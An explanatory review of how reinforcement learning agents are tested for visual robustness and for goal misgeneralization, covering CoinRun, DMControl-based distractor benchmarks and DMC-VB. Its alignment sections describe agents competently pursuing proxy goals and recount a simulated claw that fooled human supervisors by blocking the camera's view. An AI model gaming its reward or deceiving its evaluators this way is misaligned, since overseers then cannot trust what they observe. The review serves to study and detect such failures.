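# Testing reinforcement learning agents for visual robustness and for learning the right goal

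## How agents are trained and tested, and how they learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train agents for video games, simulated robots and real machines. For years, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that this produced agents that perform badly when the environment changes even slightly. Newer benchmarks therefore test agents in conditions they did not encounter in training. Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games, uses new computer-generated levels. The Distracting Control Suite and the DMControl Generalization Benchmark alter the images in simulated control tasks, for example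 by recolouring objects.

An agent can do well on such benchmarks and still have learned the wrong goal. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, the rewards are consistent with both, and an agent pursuing either goal can get full marks on a test where they still require the same behaviour. The difference shows only when the goals require different behaviour. The platform game CoinRun illustrates this clearly and is simple enough to use for explaining the basic terms.

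### CoinRun and the basic terms

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

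The state is the full situation in the game at one moment, including where the character, the obstacles and the coin are and how fast the character is moving. The agent receives only an observation of the state, here a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. A still image of a jump does not show velocity, which the agent needs to act well, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner of each image to indicate horizontal and vertical speed.

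At each time step the agent picks an action, such as jumping or stepping to the right. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts seven distinct actions. The dynamics are the rules that turn the current state and the chosen action into the next state. The agent also receives a numerical reward. In the version Langosco, Koch and colleagues used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the coin yields 10 and everything else, including staying alive and moving to the right, yields 0.

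A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from observations. In CoinRun, it is a neural network that takes the image as input and outputs a probability for each action. During training, the agent plays many episodes, each a single attempt at a level, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Cobbe and colleagues ran this training for 256 million time steps.

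The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and report that an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 steps to complete a level. A coin worth 10 then adds about 9.5 to the return if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500, so the agent earns a higher return by taking a faster route.

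A level is one configuration of the game, including its layout, object positions and starting state. CoinRun builds each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Kirk and colleagues use the more general word "context" for whatever determines the level. The context can change between episodes but not within one. An agent's expected return on a game is its average return over the levels the game can produce, weighted by how likely each level is.

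### New draws and changed distributions

Most of the relevant tests are zero-shot, meaning the agent faces conditions it never trained on and cannot learn during the test. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) allows no network updates during the test and uses two separate test sets, one inside the training distribution and one outside it.

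Testing inside the distribution means drawing new levels from the generator that produced the training levels, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun. An agent trained on only 100 levels scored 99.4 on those levels and 66.6 on new ones, so much of its apparent skill was memorization. An agent trained on 16,000 levels scored 98.0 and 97.8, which is good evidence that it can handle CoinRun levels in general. But the generator has about four billion seeds, and every one of them puts the coin at the far right. An agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end gets the same reward on all these levels as one that has learned to fetch the coin, so testing on more of them can't distinguish the two.

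For that, the tester has to change the distribution itself. The change can introduce values that never occurred in training, or it can combine familiar values in a new way. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the second case with friction and gravity. Suppose that in training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then gives the agent a new combination of values it has already met separately.

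Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin in its usual place, against a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents had seen coins and mid-level platforms in training, but never a coin on a mid-level platform.

### Two ways to fail

An agent can miss the moved coin in two ways. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal in the new situation. It may run into an obstacle and die, or get stuck, and so reach neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It may clear every obstacle, run past the coin and reach the end. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents generally showed goal misgeneralization.

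In this case, "get to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function for which the best behaviour is similar to the best behaviour for the true goal in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" to describe a pattern of behaviour, and explicitly does not require that the system represents a goal internally or desires to reach it.

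The return does not distinguish the two failures. An agent that dies at the first obstacle and an agent that runs past the coin both score 0, so telling them apart requires checking where the character ended up. In other environments the scores do differ, and the competent agent can score lower. Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's image upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its negative rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

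Capability failures and goal misgeneralization also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward those results will bring. A better predictive model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, it could make goal misgeneralization worse by helping the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

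The line between the failures is not always sharp, because one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, even that of an agent stuck against a wall. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which could be described as perfectly achieving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The usual answer, which is reasonable, is to require that the goal not be trivial. Getting stuck takes no skill, unlike reaching the end of a level full of obstacles.

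### The reward was right all along

The reward in CoinRun was correct, even though the agent missed the coin. Agents received a reward only for getting the coin, in both training and the test. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so the reward never penalised an agent for heading to the end.

This separates goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward, one that does not match what the designer wants. Ngo and colleagues recount a well-known case in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The agent learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues note that with a misspecified reward, the agent does something unintended and still scores highly on the reward function. In goal misgeneralization, it scores poorly on that function. Checking the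 reward function for errors will therefore not prevent the CoinRun failure, which came from a gap in the training levels.

### Where the distinction came from

Concern about agents learning the wrong goal predates the experiments. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with distinguishing in 2018 between benign failures, in which an agent is merely inept in a new situation, and malign failures, in which it capably pursues an unintended goal.

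Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the idea in June 2019. They wrote mainly about a narrower case, trained networks that themselves search for good actions according to some objective. They warned that such a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". In their thought experiment, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the door or to the red objects, and its training record is not enough to predict which.

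In the short note *2-D Robustness* (August 2019), Mikulik, a member of the same group, proposed splitting robustness into two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. People had usually treated it as one. On this view, more robustness is not always better, since a system that becomes confused in a new situation may be preferable to one that stays competent at the wrong task. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately. A single score is easier to measure, by comparing performance before and after the situation changes.

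An early version of the CoinRun work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, used the term "objective robustness failures". The full 2022 paper describes its results as the first empirical demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, and it adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. It also tied the idea less closely to Hubinger's theory, since an agent can misgeneralize in this way without running any internal search. Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning to other systems, including language models. They also required that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and they count the case as a capability failure if it cannot.

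### What a test can change

Whether a test can reveal a proxy goal depends on what the test changes, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of change in these benchmarks.

| What changes | Example in CoinRun | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | New background or colours, same game underneath | Does the agent still recognise the situation when it looks different? |
| Level layout | New platforms and obstacles, coin still at the end | Does the agent's skill carry over to places it has not seen? |
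| Dynamics | The character falls faster or jumps less high | Can the agent still get where it is going when its actions have different effects? |
| Link between the goal and other features | The coin lies away from the right-hand end | Which of the things that went together in training does the agent pursue? |

The research literature sorts tests somewhat differently. Kirk and colleagues distinguish changes to the state, the dynamics, the observation and the reward function, and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) has nearly the same list. Under both schemes, moving the coin is a change of state, like rearranging the platforms. The reward function is unchanged because the coin still gives a reward of 10. This classification is sound, but it groups changes that separate the goal from the features that accompany it with changes that do not. Of the 55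 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 42 vary the state, but that figure alone does not show how many ever make that separation.

The accompanying feature can also be something other than a position. In the maze with the red doors it is a colour, so a change of appearance would break its link with the goal. In the example with the partner and the spheres, it is another character's behaviour. Changes to the dynamics could in principle break the link too, but studies of such changes usually have another aim. For instance, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies properties such as gravity and friction under a fixed reward function to test whether an agent can adapt to physics it has not met.

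Rendering is among the easiest things to change, since a programmer can recolour a simulated scene without changing the underlying simulation. Ten of the 55 environments vary only the rendering, including the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

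## What the visual distractor benchmarks change and keep fixed

The main benchmarks for visual robustness build on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated control tasks that DeepMind released in 2018. In walker walk, a two-legged figure has to walk at a set speed. In ball in cup catch, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it by a string. Other tasks include swinging up a pole on a cart and spinning a hinged object with a finger. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores range from 0 to 1,000.

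In the original suite, the camera view, lighting and background stay constant in each task. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in the image therefore reflects a change in something relevant to the task. An agent trained there never has to learn to ignore anything. The newer benchmarks leave the physics unchanged but add visual distractors, which are things in the image that vary but are irrelevant to the task.

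### Appearance shifts, stated formally

Four components describe such a task: a distribution of initial states ρ₀, the dynamics P, the reward function r, and a rendering function g that turns the state into an image. An episode under a policy π then runs as follows:

s₀ ~ ρ₀, oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ), sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) at each step. The extra input eₜ stands for the distractors, such as the background and the camera angle. The distractors may change over time, but the agent's actions do not affect them, and they do not affect the state or the reward.

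An appearance shift changes the rendering and nothing else:

training: (ρ₀, P, r, g) → test: (ρ₀, P, r, g′)

Here g′ includes both a new way of drawing the scene and a new range of distractors. Test episodes can start from different states, as long as the distribution of starting states stays the same.

Recent papers use several versions of this definition. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, consider a family of environments that share states and dynamics but have different observation spaces. The agent trains in one environment and has to do well in all. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, split the state into two parts. One contains what matters for control, including joint positions, velocities and goal location. The other contains the camera viewpoint, the background and the agent's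 colour, and it evolves on its own.

Neither P nor r depends on the image, so the same actions from the same state earn the same reward on average, whatever the scene looks like. A policy that reads the state directly would therefore score the same before and after the shift. If an agent that works from images loses return, the cause must be the images or how its network processes them.

The definition allows renderings that hide the task, such as a black screen. We would learn little about the agent from a low score on such a test, because even the best policy would have to act without seeing the task. Ortiz and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the state can be recovered from the observations. They give the agent three consecutive frames at a time so that it can infer velocities.

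### Training on clean images: the DMControl Generalization Benchmark

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced a benchmark that follows this scheme closely. An agent trains for 500,000 steps in one fixed environment with the standard appearance. The benchmark then tests it on four sets of altered images that it did not see in training.

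| Test set | What changes |
|---|---|
| color_easy | Random colours for the background, the floor and the agent's body, within a narrower range |
| color_hard | The same, within a wider range |
| video_easy | A natural video replaces the skybox, the distant backdrop of the scene |
| video_hard | A natural video replaces the entire background |

The difference between video_easy and video_hard is larger than a reader would expect from the names. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) note in *Focus On What Matters* that video_hard also removes the floor and the walker's shadow, which help an agent see where the body is.

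Hansen and Wang used the benchmark to test their own training method, SODA. It builds on data augmentation, which alters training images so that the network learns to cope with variety. Earlier methods usually trained the policy on the altered images, which can make learning unstable. SODA trains the policy on ordinary images and uses altered ones only for a separate training task. In the most successful version, each image is blended half and half with an unrelated photograph. The network is trained to produce nearly the same internal features for the blend as for the original, so it learns to ignore the photograph.

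They compared it with RAD, a simpler method that crops the training images at random. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | RAD, color_hard | SODA, color_hard | RAD, video_easy | SODA, video_easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 400 | 692 | 606 | 768 |
| Walker stand | 644 | 893 | 745 | 955 |
| Cartpole swingup | 590 | 805 | 373 | 758 |
| Ball in cup catch | 541 | 949 | 481 | 875 |
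| Finger spin | 667 | 793 | 400 | 695 |

For comparison, Stone and colleagues trained the same base algorithm with RAD's cropping, and it scored 962 on ball in cup catch with unaltered images. The implementations differ, but a video background seems to have cut the RAD agent's score by about half, and SODA recovered most of the loss. SODA also helped on the recoloured test scenes, although the photographs used in its training look nothing like them.

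On video_hard, RAD's scores fell to 56 on walker walk and 110 on cartpole swingup, while SODA scored 381 and 429. Hansen and Wang suspected that the agents had overfitted to incidental features of the training images. They found that their baseline agents tended to rely on cues such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but be missing in the test.

Two of the other methods tested were not strictly zero-shot. PAD keeps adapting its network to the images it receives during deployment. Another baseline trained on random colours from the test distribution, so the colour test was not zero-shot for it. With video backgrounds, this baseline did better than RAD on some tasks but much worse on ball in cup catch, where it scored 232 against RAD's 481, so training on varied colours did not reliably prepare an agent for varied backgrounds.

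### Training among distractors: the Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues at Google's robotics group added three distractors to six DMControl tasks, varying the camera, the colours and the background. Their software alters the scene just before the simulator draws each image, and the physics stays the same. A number between 0 and 1 sets the difficulty for the camera and the colours, while the background's difficulty usually depends on the number of videos.

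| Distractor | What varies | What the setting means |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Viewing angle, roll and distance | At 1, up to 90 degrees of rotation and 0.5 to 2.5 times the usual distance. At 0.1, up to 9 degrees and 0.95 to 1.15 times |
| Colour | The colours of all bodies in the scene | The largest allowed change in each of the red, green and blue channels |
| Background | Real video footage behind the scene | The number of different videos, up to 60. One experiment instead blends the video with the original backdrop, with a weight from 0 to 1 |

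Each distractor has a static and a dynamic setting. In the static setting, the program samples a camera position, a set of colours and a single video frame at the start of an episode and keeps them until the end. In the dynamic setting, the camera drifts, the colours shift gradually and the video plays.

The suite's main benchmark combines all three distractors. The easy version sets the camera and colour distractors to 0.1 and uses four videos. The medium version sets them to 0.2 and uses eight. Stone and colleagues also ran a "blind" baseline with the medium settings and the camera turned backwards, so that the agent could see nothing relevant to the task. This baseline gives a lower bound on what a useful agent should score and is a deliberate example of a rendering that hides the state.

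Unlike Hansen and Wang's benchmark, this one includes the distractors in both training and testing. Its scores therefore measure whether an agent can learn the task while irrelevant things move and change in the image. The results below are averages over the six tasks after 500,000 steps. SAC (soft actor-critic) and QT-Opt are standard learning algorithms, and RAD again stands for random cropping.

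| Method | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

SAC+RAD fell from 836 without distractors to 270 on the easy dynamic benchmark and 89 on the medium one. Plain SAC scored 86 on the medium benchmark, so cropping added almost nothing there. Stone and colleagues report that methods on this benchmark barely beat the blind baseline. These agents never learned the tasks properly, so the fall from 836 to 89 does not show a failure to generalize.

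The combination was also harder than the separate distractors would suggest. On the medium dynamic settings, SAC+RAD kept 45% of its clean score with only the camera moving, 71% with only the colours changing and 81% with only the video backgrounds. If the effects were independent, the agent would keep the product of the three with all of them switched on:

0.45 × 0.71 × 0.81 ≈ 0.26

It actually kept 11%. The gap was sometimes small, such as 22% against an expected 24% for the same method on the easy static benchmark, but the measured score fell below the product in all 16 comparisons (four methods on four benchmarks). A tester who tries each distractor separately will therefore tend to overestimate how well an agent copes with all of them together.

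Stone and colleagues also ran a zero-shot experiment, training agents on clean images and then testing them with one distractor at a time. The best methods lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6, a camera setting of only 0.2, or with a faint video background blended in at a weight below 0.1. Whether the distractors moved made little difference.

Across the two experiments, the benefit of training with a distractor depended on its type. Training with moving cameras improved scores under camera changes, and training with videos helped considerably against videos, but training with random colours hardly helped. Adding more training videos raised scores on unseen videos until those scores levelled off. It also lowered scores on the training videos themselves, presumably because agents had more variety to cope with.

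### Recorded data and hidden goals in DMC-VB

Ortiz and colleagues at Google DeepMind built DMC-VB for agents that learn from recordings, whereas agents in the previous two benchmarks learn by trial and error. Each of its datasets holds a million steps from controllers whose skill ranges from random to expert. The locomotion tasks are walker walk, cheetah run and humanoid walk, with three visual settings. One has no distractors. The static setting has a background image, a random fixed viewpoint and a random body colour, and the dynamic setting has a video background and a moving camera. The test distractors are new to the agent but come from the same distribution as those in the training recordings.

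The most successful method overall was also one of the simplest. Behavioural cloning trains a network to reproduce the recorded action for each image, without using the reward. DMC-VB stores the true state alongside each image, so Ortiz and colleagues could train a second network on states and see how much the first one loses by having to work from images. These are the scores after training on expert recordings:

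| Task | From states | Images, no distractors | Images, static | Images, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah run | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid walk | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

The distractors barely affected performance on the walker but ruined it on the humanoid. Since the state-based network scores the same whatever the images look like, the gap between its score and the others' measures how much performance is lost by working from images. Ortiz and colleagues tested each agent every 20,000 training steps and reported its best result, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

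Surprisingly, pretraining the visual part of the network separately did not help on the full expert and medium datasets. The weakest method pretrained the network to predict its own internal features for the next image from the current image and action. The walker scored only 59 with this method, even without distractors. With DINO, a network pretrained on other images, the walker scored 594 without distractors but only 33 with dynamic ones. Pretraining did help when expert recordings were scarce. In that test, the network learned its visual features from a large set of mediocre recordings and its actions from only 20 expert episodes.

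DMC-VB also contains tasks with "hidden goals", a name that could suggest a test of which goal an agent has learned. A simulated four-legged ant has to reach a green sphere in a maze. In the ordinary version, the sphere is visible and its position changes between episodes. In the hidden version, the simulator does not draw the sphere, so the recordings show the ant walking to a spot that is unmarked in the image.

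Ortiz and colleagues used these recordings in two stages. They first trained the visual part of a network on a million steps in which the ant walked from random starting points to random invisible destinations. They then froze that part and trained the policy on ten expert episodes that all had the same start and the same invisible destination. Agents pretrained this way did better than agents trained only on the ten episodes.

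This tests whether visual features transfer to a new task with little data. It does not test goal generalization, because the agent receives demonstrations of the exact route it has to walk and never has to apply a learned goal in a new situation where two candidate goals would lead it to different places. An ant that misses the destination has most likely copied the route badly.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

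The SODA results are now out of date. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of ten methods on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, including their own, T2RD. T2RD trains the network to separate task-relevant information from the rest and passes only the relevant information to the policy. The scores below are averages over the five tasks in their table for four of the methods. DrQ is an augmentation method from the same period as RAD. SGQN maps which pixels influence the agent's decisions and uses these maps to exclude irrelevant pixels.

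| Method | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SODA | 826 | 807 | 428 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

Colour changes and simple video backgrounds now lower the best agents' scores relatively little. Scores still differ noticeably between methods on the hardest test set, video_hard, and progress there is less steady than the claims of new records suggest. T2RD had the best score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test set, but SGQN, an older method, is ahead on average on video_hard. On the walker walk task in that set, T2RD scored 444 and SGQN scored 739.

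Such tables also depend on which methods they include. The 2026 comparison omits the method of Zhang and colleagues, who had reported 904 on walker walk with video_easy in 2024, against 821 for T2RD. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. SODA reached 518 on this task when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with smaller batches of data, while Hansen and Wang had reported 768. Wang and colleagues list SODA at 857 on ball in cup catch with video_easy instead of the original 875, with the same standard deviation, so they appear to have swapped two digits. Differences of a few dozen points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

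Some recent work tests agents on a broader range of distractions. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven types of distraction, whereas most earlier studies used only background colours and background videos. Its agents plan ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. A strange image can cause errors in such an agent twice, first when the network encodes the image and again when the model predicts several steps ahead from the faulty encoding. VIGOR therefore trains the model to make the same predictions from altered images as from lightly shifted ones. It averaged 777.6 on six DMControl tasks, compared with 599.1 for the planning agent it builds on and 752.0 for the next best method. These averages are not comparable with the scores in the table above because they cover different tasks, distractions and difficulty levels.

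In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on damaged images. Their test adds rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or compression to each frame, and switches between them about every five steps. The dynamics and the reward function stay the same, so this too is an appearance shift. The average score of DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a learned model, fell from 769 to 562. A separate network that repairs each frame before the agent receives it raised the score to 730. But that network had trained on pairs of clean and damaged frames made with the same seven effects, so the result is not comparable with those of agents that trained only on clean images. On six kinds of damage the network had not trained on, it preserved between 70% and 97% of the clean score.

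The Distracting Control Suite scores above date from 2021, and the DMC-VB scores from 2024. The 2021 scores come from methods like RAD, which newer methods have clearly outperformed on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Those scores show how hard the suite was when it appeared, but they are a poor guide to how an agent from 2026 would score on it.

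## Why a change of appearance rarely exposes a proxy goal

An agent with a high score on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark copes well with strange colours and backgrounds. That is little evidence that it has learned the right goal. The argument has three premises:

1. The intended goal and the proxy goal both depend on the underlying state, such as where the character and the coin are, and not on how the state looks.
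2. The test changes only the rendering.
3. On the levels in the test, the best behaviour for the proxy goal is also the best behaviour for the intended goal.

It follows that an agent pursuing the proxy goal gets the same score as one pursuing the intended goal, provided both see equally well.

To make this exact, split each agent into a part that works out the state from the image and a rule that picks an action in that state. Let μ be the best rule for the intended goal, ν the best rule for the proxy goal, and J(μ, g) the expected return of μ under rendering g. If both agents still recover the state under a new rendering g′, both take the same actions as before and their returns do not change. Therefore

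J(μ, g′) − J(ν, g′) = J(μ, g) − J(ν, g) = 0

The last step uses the third premise. If pursuing the proxy earns the agent slightly less reward on these levels, the difference is small instead of zero, but the new rendering still does not increase it.

The table below applies this to CoinRun, using illustrative numbers, not measurements. The example has two skilled agents, no discounting, and a coin moved to a place that is not on the way to the right-hand end.

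| Policy | Ordinary level | New background | Moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs to the right-hand end | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A fall in the score would not show which agent has the wrong goal either. If the new background makes both agents run into obstacles on three levels out of ten, both average 7. It also matters that they see equally well, because the agent that runs to the right never needs to find the coin. A background full of yellow circles could mislead the coin-seeking agent and leave the other unaffected, and the agent with the wrong goal would then score higher.

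Some researchers measure robustness to appearance without using the score. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, took images from Procgen training levels and replaced the background with one from another game. They then compared the agent's action probabilities for the two images, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when the probabilities are identical. A standard algorithm, PPO, averaged 0.25 and their own method averaged 0.16, so their agents were less sensitive to the background. However, both policies in the table could have a divergence of 0.

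### Proxies in the image itself

The first premise fails if the agent relies on something in the image that only accompanies progress. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* and named it observational overfitting. It occurs when an agent learns to depend on features of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics.

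The main example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which an agent was trained on 47 levels and rewarded for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced the agent, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The game is deterministic, so the timer is a good indication of how far the character has got. The background moves backwards as the character moves forwards, so it also tracks progress.

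Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gain is probably real, though modest.

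A simple linear control problem from the same paper shows why training does not prevent this. Suppose the best action is always a = Ps, where s is the state and P a fixed matrix. The observation contains the state in two encodings, one that is the same in every level and one that changes from level to level. After training on a single level, the agent may have learned any policy of the form

a = αPs₁ + (1 − α)Ps₂

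Here s₁ is the state decoded from the fixed encoding, and s₂ is the state decoded from the other encoding using the training level's code. In training, both equal s, so every value of α gives the best action. In a new level, s₂ is wrong, and only α = 1 still gives the best action. Song and colleagues proved that in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the second term, so the agent overfits.

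Distractor tests do catch this kind of dependence, because they change the part of the image that the agent should have ignored. For instance, an agent that relies on the walker's shadow loses reward when a video background removes it. But the low score does not show that the agent had a wrong goal. A Sonic agent that times its jumps by the clock will jump at the wrong moments on a new level, but it may still be trying to go right, as intended, in which case the failure is one of capability. An agent that had learned to keep the clouds moving would have a proxy goal based on the image, and its score could fall in the same way.

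These tests also detect a proxy only if it depends on something the tests change. Song and colleagues point out that a policy unaffected by the changing part of the image earns the same reward whatever that part looks like. This is true both of a policy that has learned to fetch the coin and of one that watches the platforms and runs to the right-hand end.

A change of camera can expose a proxy tied to a position on the screen. DMControl's point-mass task rewards the agent for moving a small mass into a target that is always at the origin. If the camera is also centred on the origin, the goals "go to the target", "go to the origin" and "go to the middle of the image" all lead to the same behaviour. Shifting the camera distinguishes "go to the middle of the image" from the other two, but only moving the target distinguishes "go to the target" from "go to the origin".

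Camera changes lowered scores considerably in the Distracting Control Suite. An agent could lose reward under these changes because it had learned a proxy goal based on screen position, or because it misjudged joint angles from an unfamiliar viewpoint. Stone and colleagues did not test whether the agents had learned such a proxy.

### When colour identifies the goal

The second premise, that the test changes only the rendering, is doubtful when the goal has a colour. Hansen and Wang tested SODA on a simulated robot arm that has to push a yellow cube to a red disc. In each 50-step episode, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the cube is at the disc, minus a small penalty proportional to the distance between them. It trains in one fixed scene, and the tests use random colours or video backgrounds, along with random changes to the camera, lighting and textures.

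In the DMControl tasks, Hansen and Wang randomized the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body. For the robot task, they mention only "random colors" and do not specify whether these include the cube and the disc. With random colours, SODA's average return fell from 21.3 to 18.0, while the baseline's fell from 14.5 to 7.2. This shows that SODA works in unfamiliar surroundings. If the cube and the disc also changed colour, it also shows that SODA can find both objects by something other than colour, such as shape.

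When there is only one cube and one disc, recolouring them leaves the task clear. A second task might have a red disc and a blue disc, and reward the agent for pushing the cube to the red one. The test swaps the discs' colours, but the simulator keeps rewarding the original location. Only the rendering has changed, since every position and reward is the same. Yet an agent that pushes the cube to the red disc, as the designer asked, now gets a low score. Recolouring therefore counts as an appearance shift only if the intended goal does not depend on colour.

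*Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) reports that its robot manipulation agent coped well with a different table, a different background and colourful distractors, but failed when the target object changed colour. Attention maps showed that the agent concentrated on the target and ignored irrelevant parts of the scene, and the paper attributes the sensitivity to the target's colour to this focus. The sensitivity is a fault if the designer wants the robot to handle the object in any colour, but not if the robot has to pick out red objects, because it should then respond when the object is no longer red.

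### Which control tasks offer a rival goal

How far the third premise holds depends on the task. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, describe what each of the original tasks rewards. These are the main types:

| Task | What earns reward | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | An upright torso at sufficient height, and forward speed | None |
| Cheetah run | Forward speed, up to 10 metres per second | None |
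| Cartpole swingup | Swinging a pole up and balancing it | None |
| Finger spin | Keeping a hinged body rotating | None |
| Ball in cup catch | Having the ball in the cup | One ball, attached to the cup |
| Point-mass | Being inside the target | Always at the origin |
| Reacher | Having the tip of the arm inside a sphere | One sphere, at a random location |

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark uses only walker, cartpole, cup and finger tasks. None of them has a target that moves independently of the agent, or a second object that the agent could pursue by mistake. The starting states vary because Tassa and colleagues wanted to prevent agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of movements, but this variation does not create another goal that the agent could learn instead.

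The Distracting Control Suite includes reacher, a task in which an arm must reach a randomly placed sphere. An agent that always reached for the same spot would already do badly in training, so the task rules out that proxy goal regardless of how the scene looks. It doesn't rule out others, because the sphere is the only target in the scene. For example, an agent would make the same movements whether its goal was to reach the sphere or to reach whatever is not part of the arm.

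*CompILE* (2018) shows how one could add competing objects to reacher. In its version, a scene contains up to six objects from ten types, each with its own colour, and the arm has to visit three or five of them in a set order. An arm that always went to the nearest object would often visit the wrong one.

Tasks with no target can have proxy goals too. The cheetah's reward at speed v, in metres per second, is

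r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

An agent that aims for exactly 10 metres per second and one that runs as fast as it can both earn the full reward once they are fast enough. Tassa and colleagues note that running backwards or sideways can also solve the humanoid tasks, so "run forwards" and "move fast in any direction" can earn the same reward. Changing the colours and backgrounds does not make either pair of goals easier to tell apart.

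### Learning to ignore what marks the goal

Training for visual robustness can also cause the opposite error, an agent that ignores a feature that marks the goal. Many methods train the network to respond to an altered image as it does to the original. Raileanu and colleagues state when this is legitimate. An alteration f must preserve both the best policy π and the value V, the expected future return:

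π(a | s) = π(a | f(s)) and V(s) = V(f(s))

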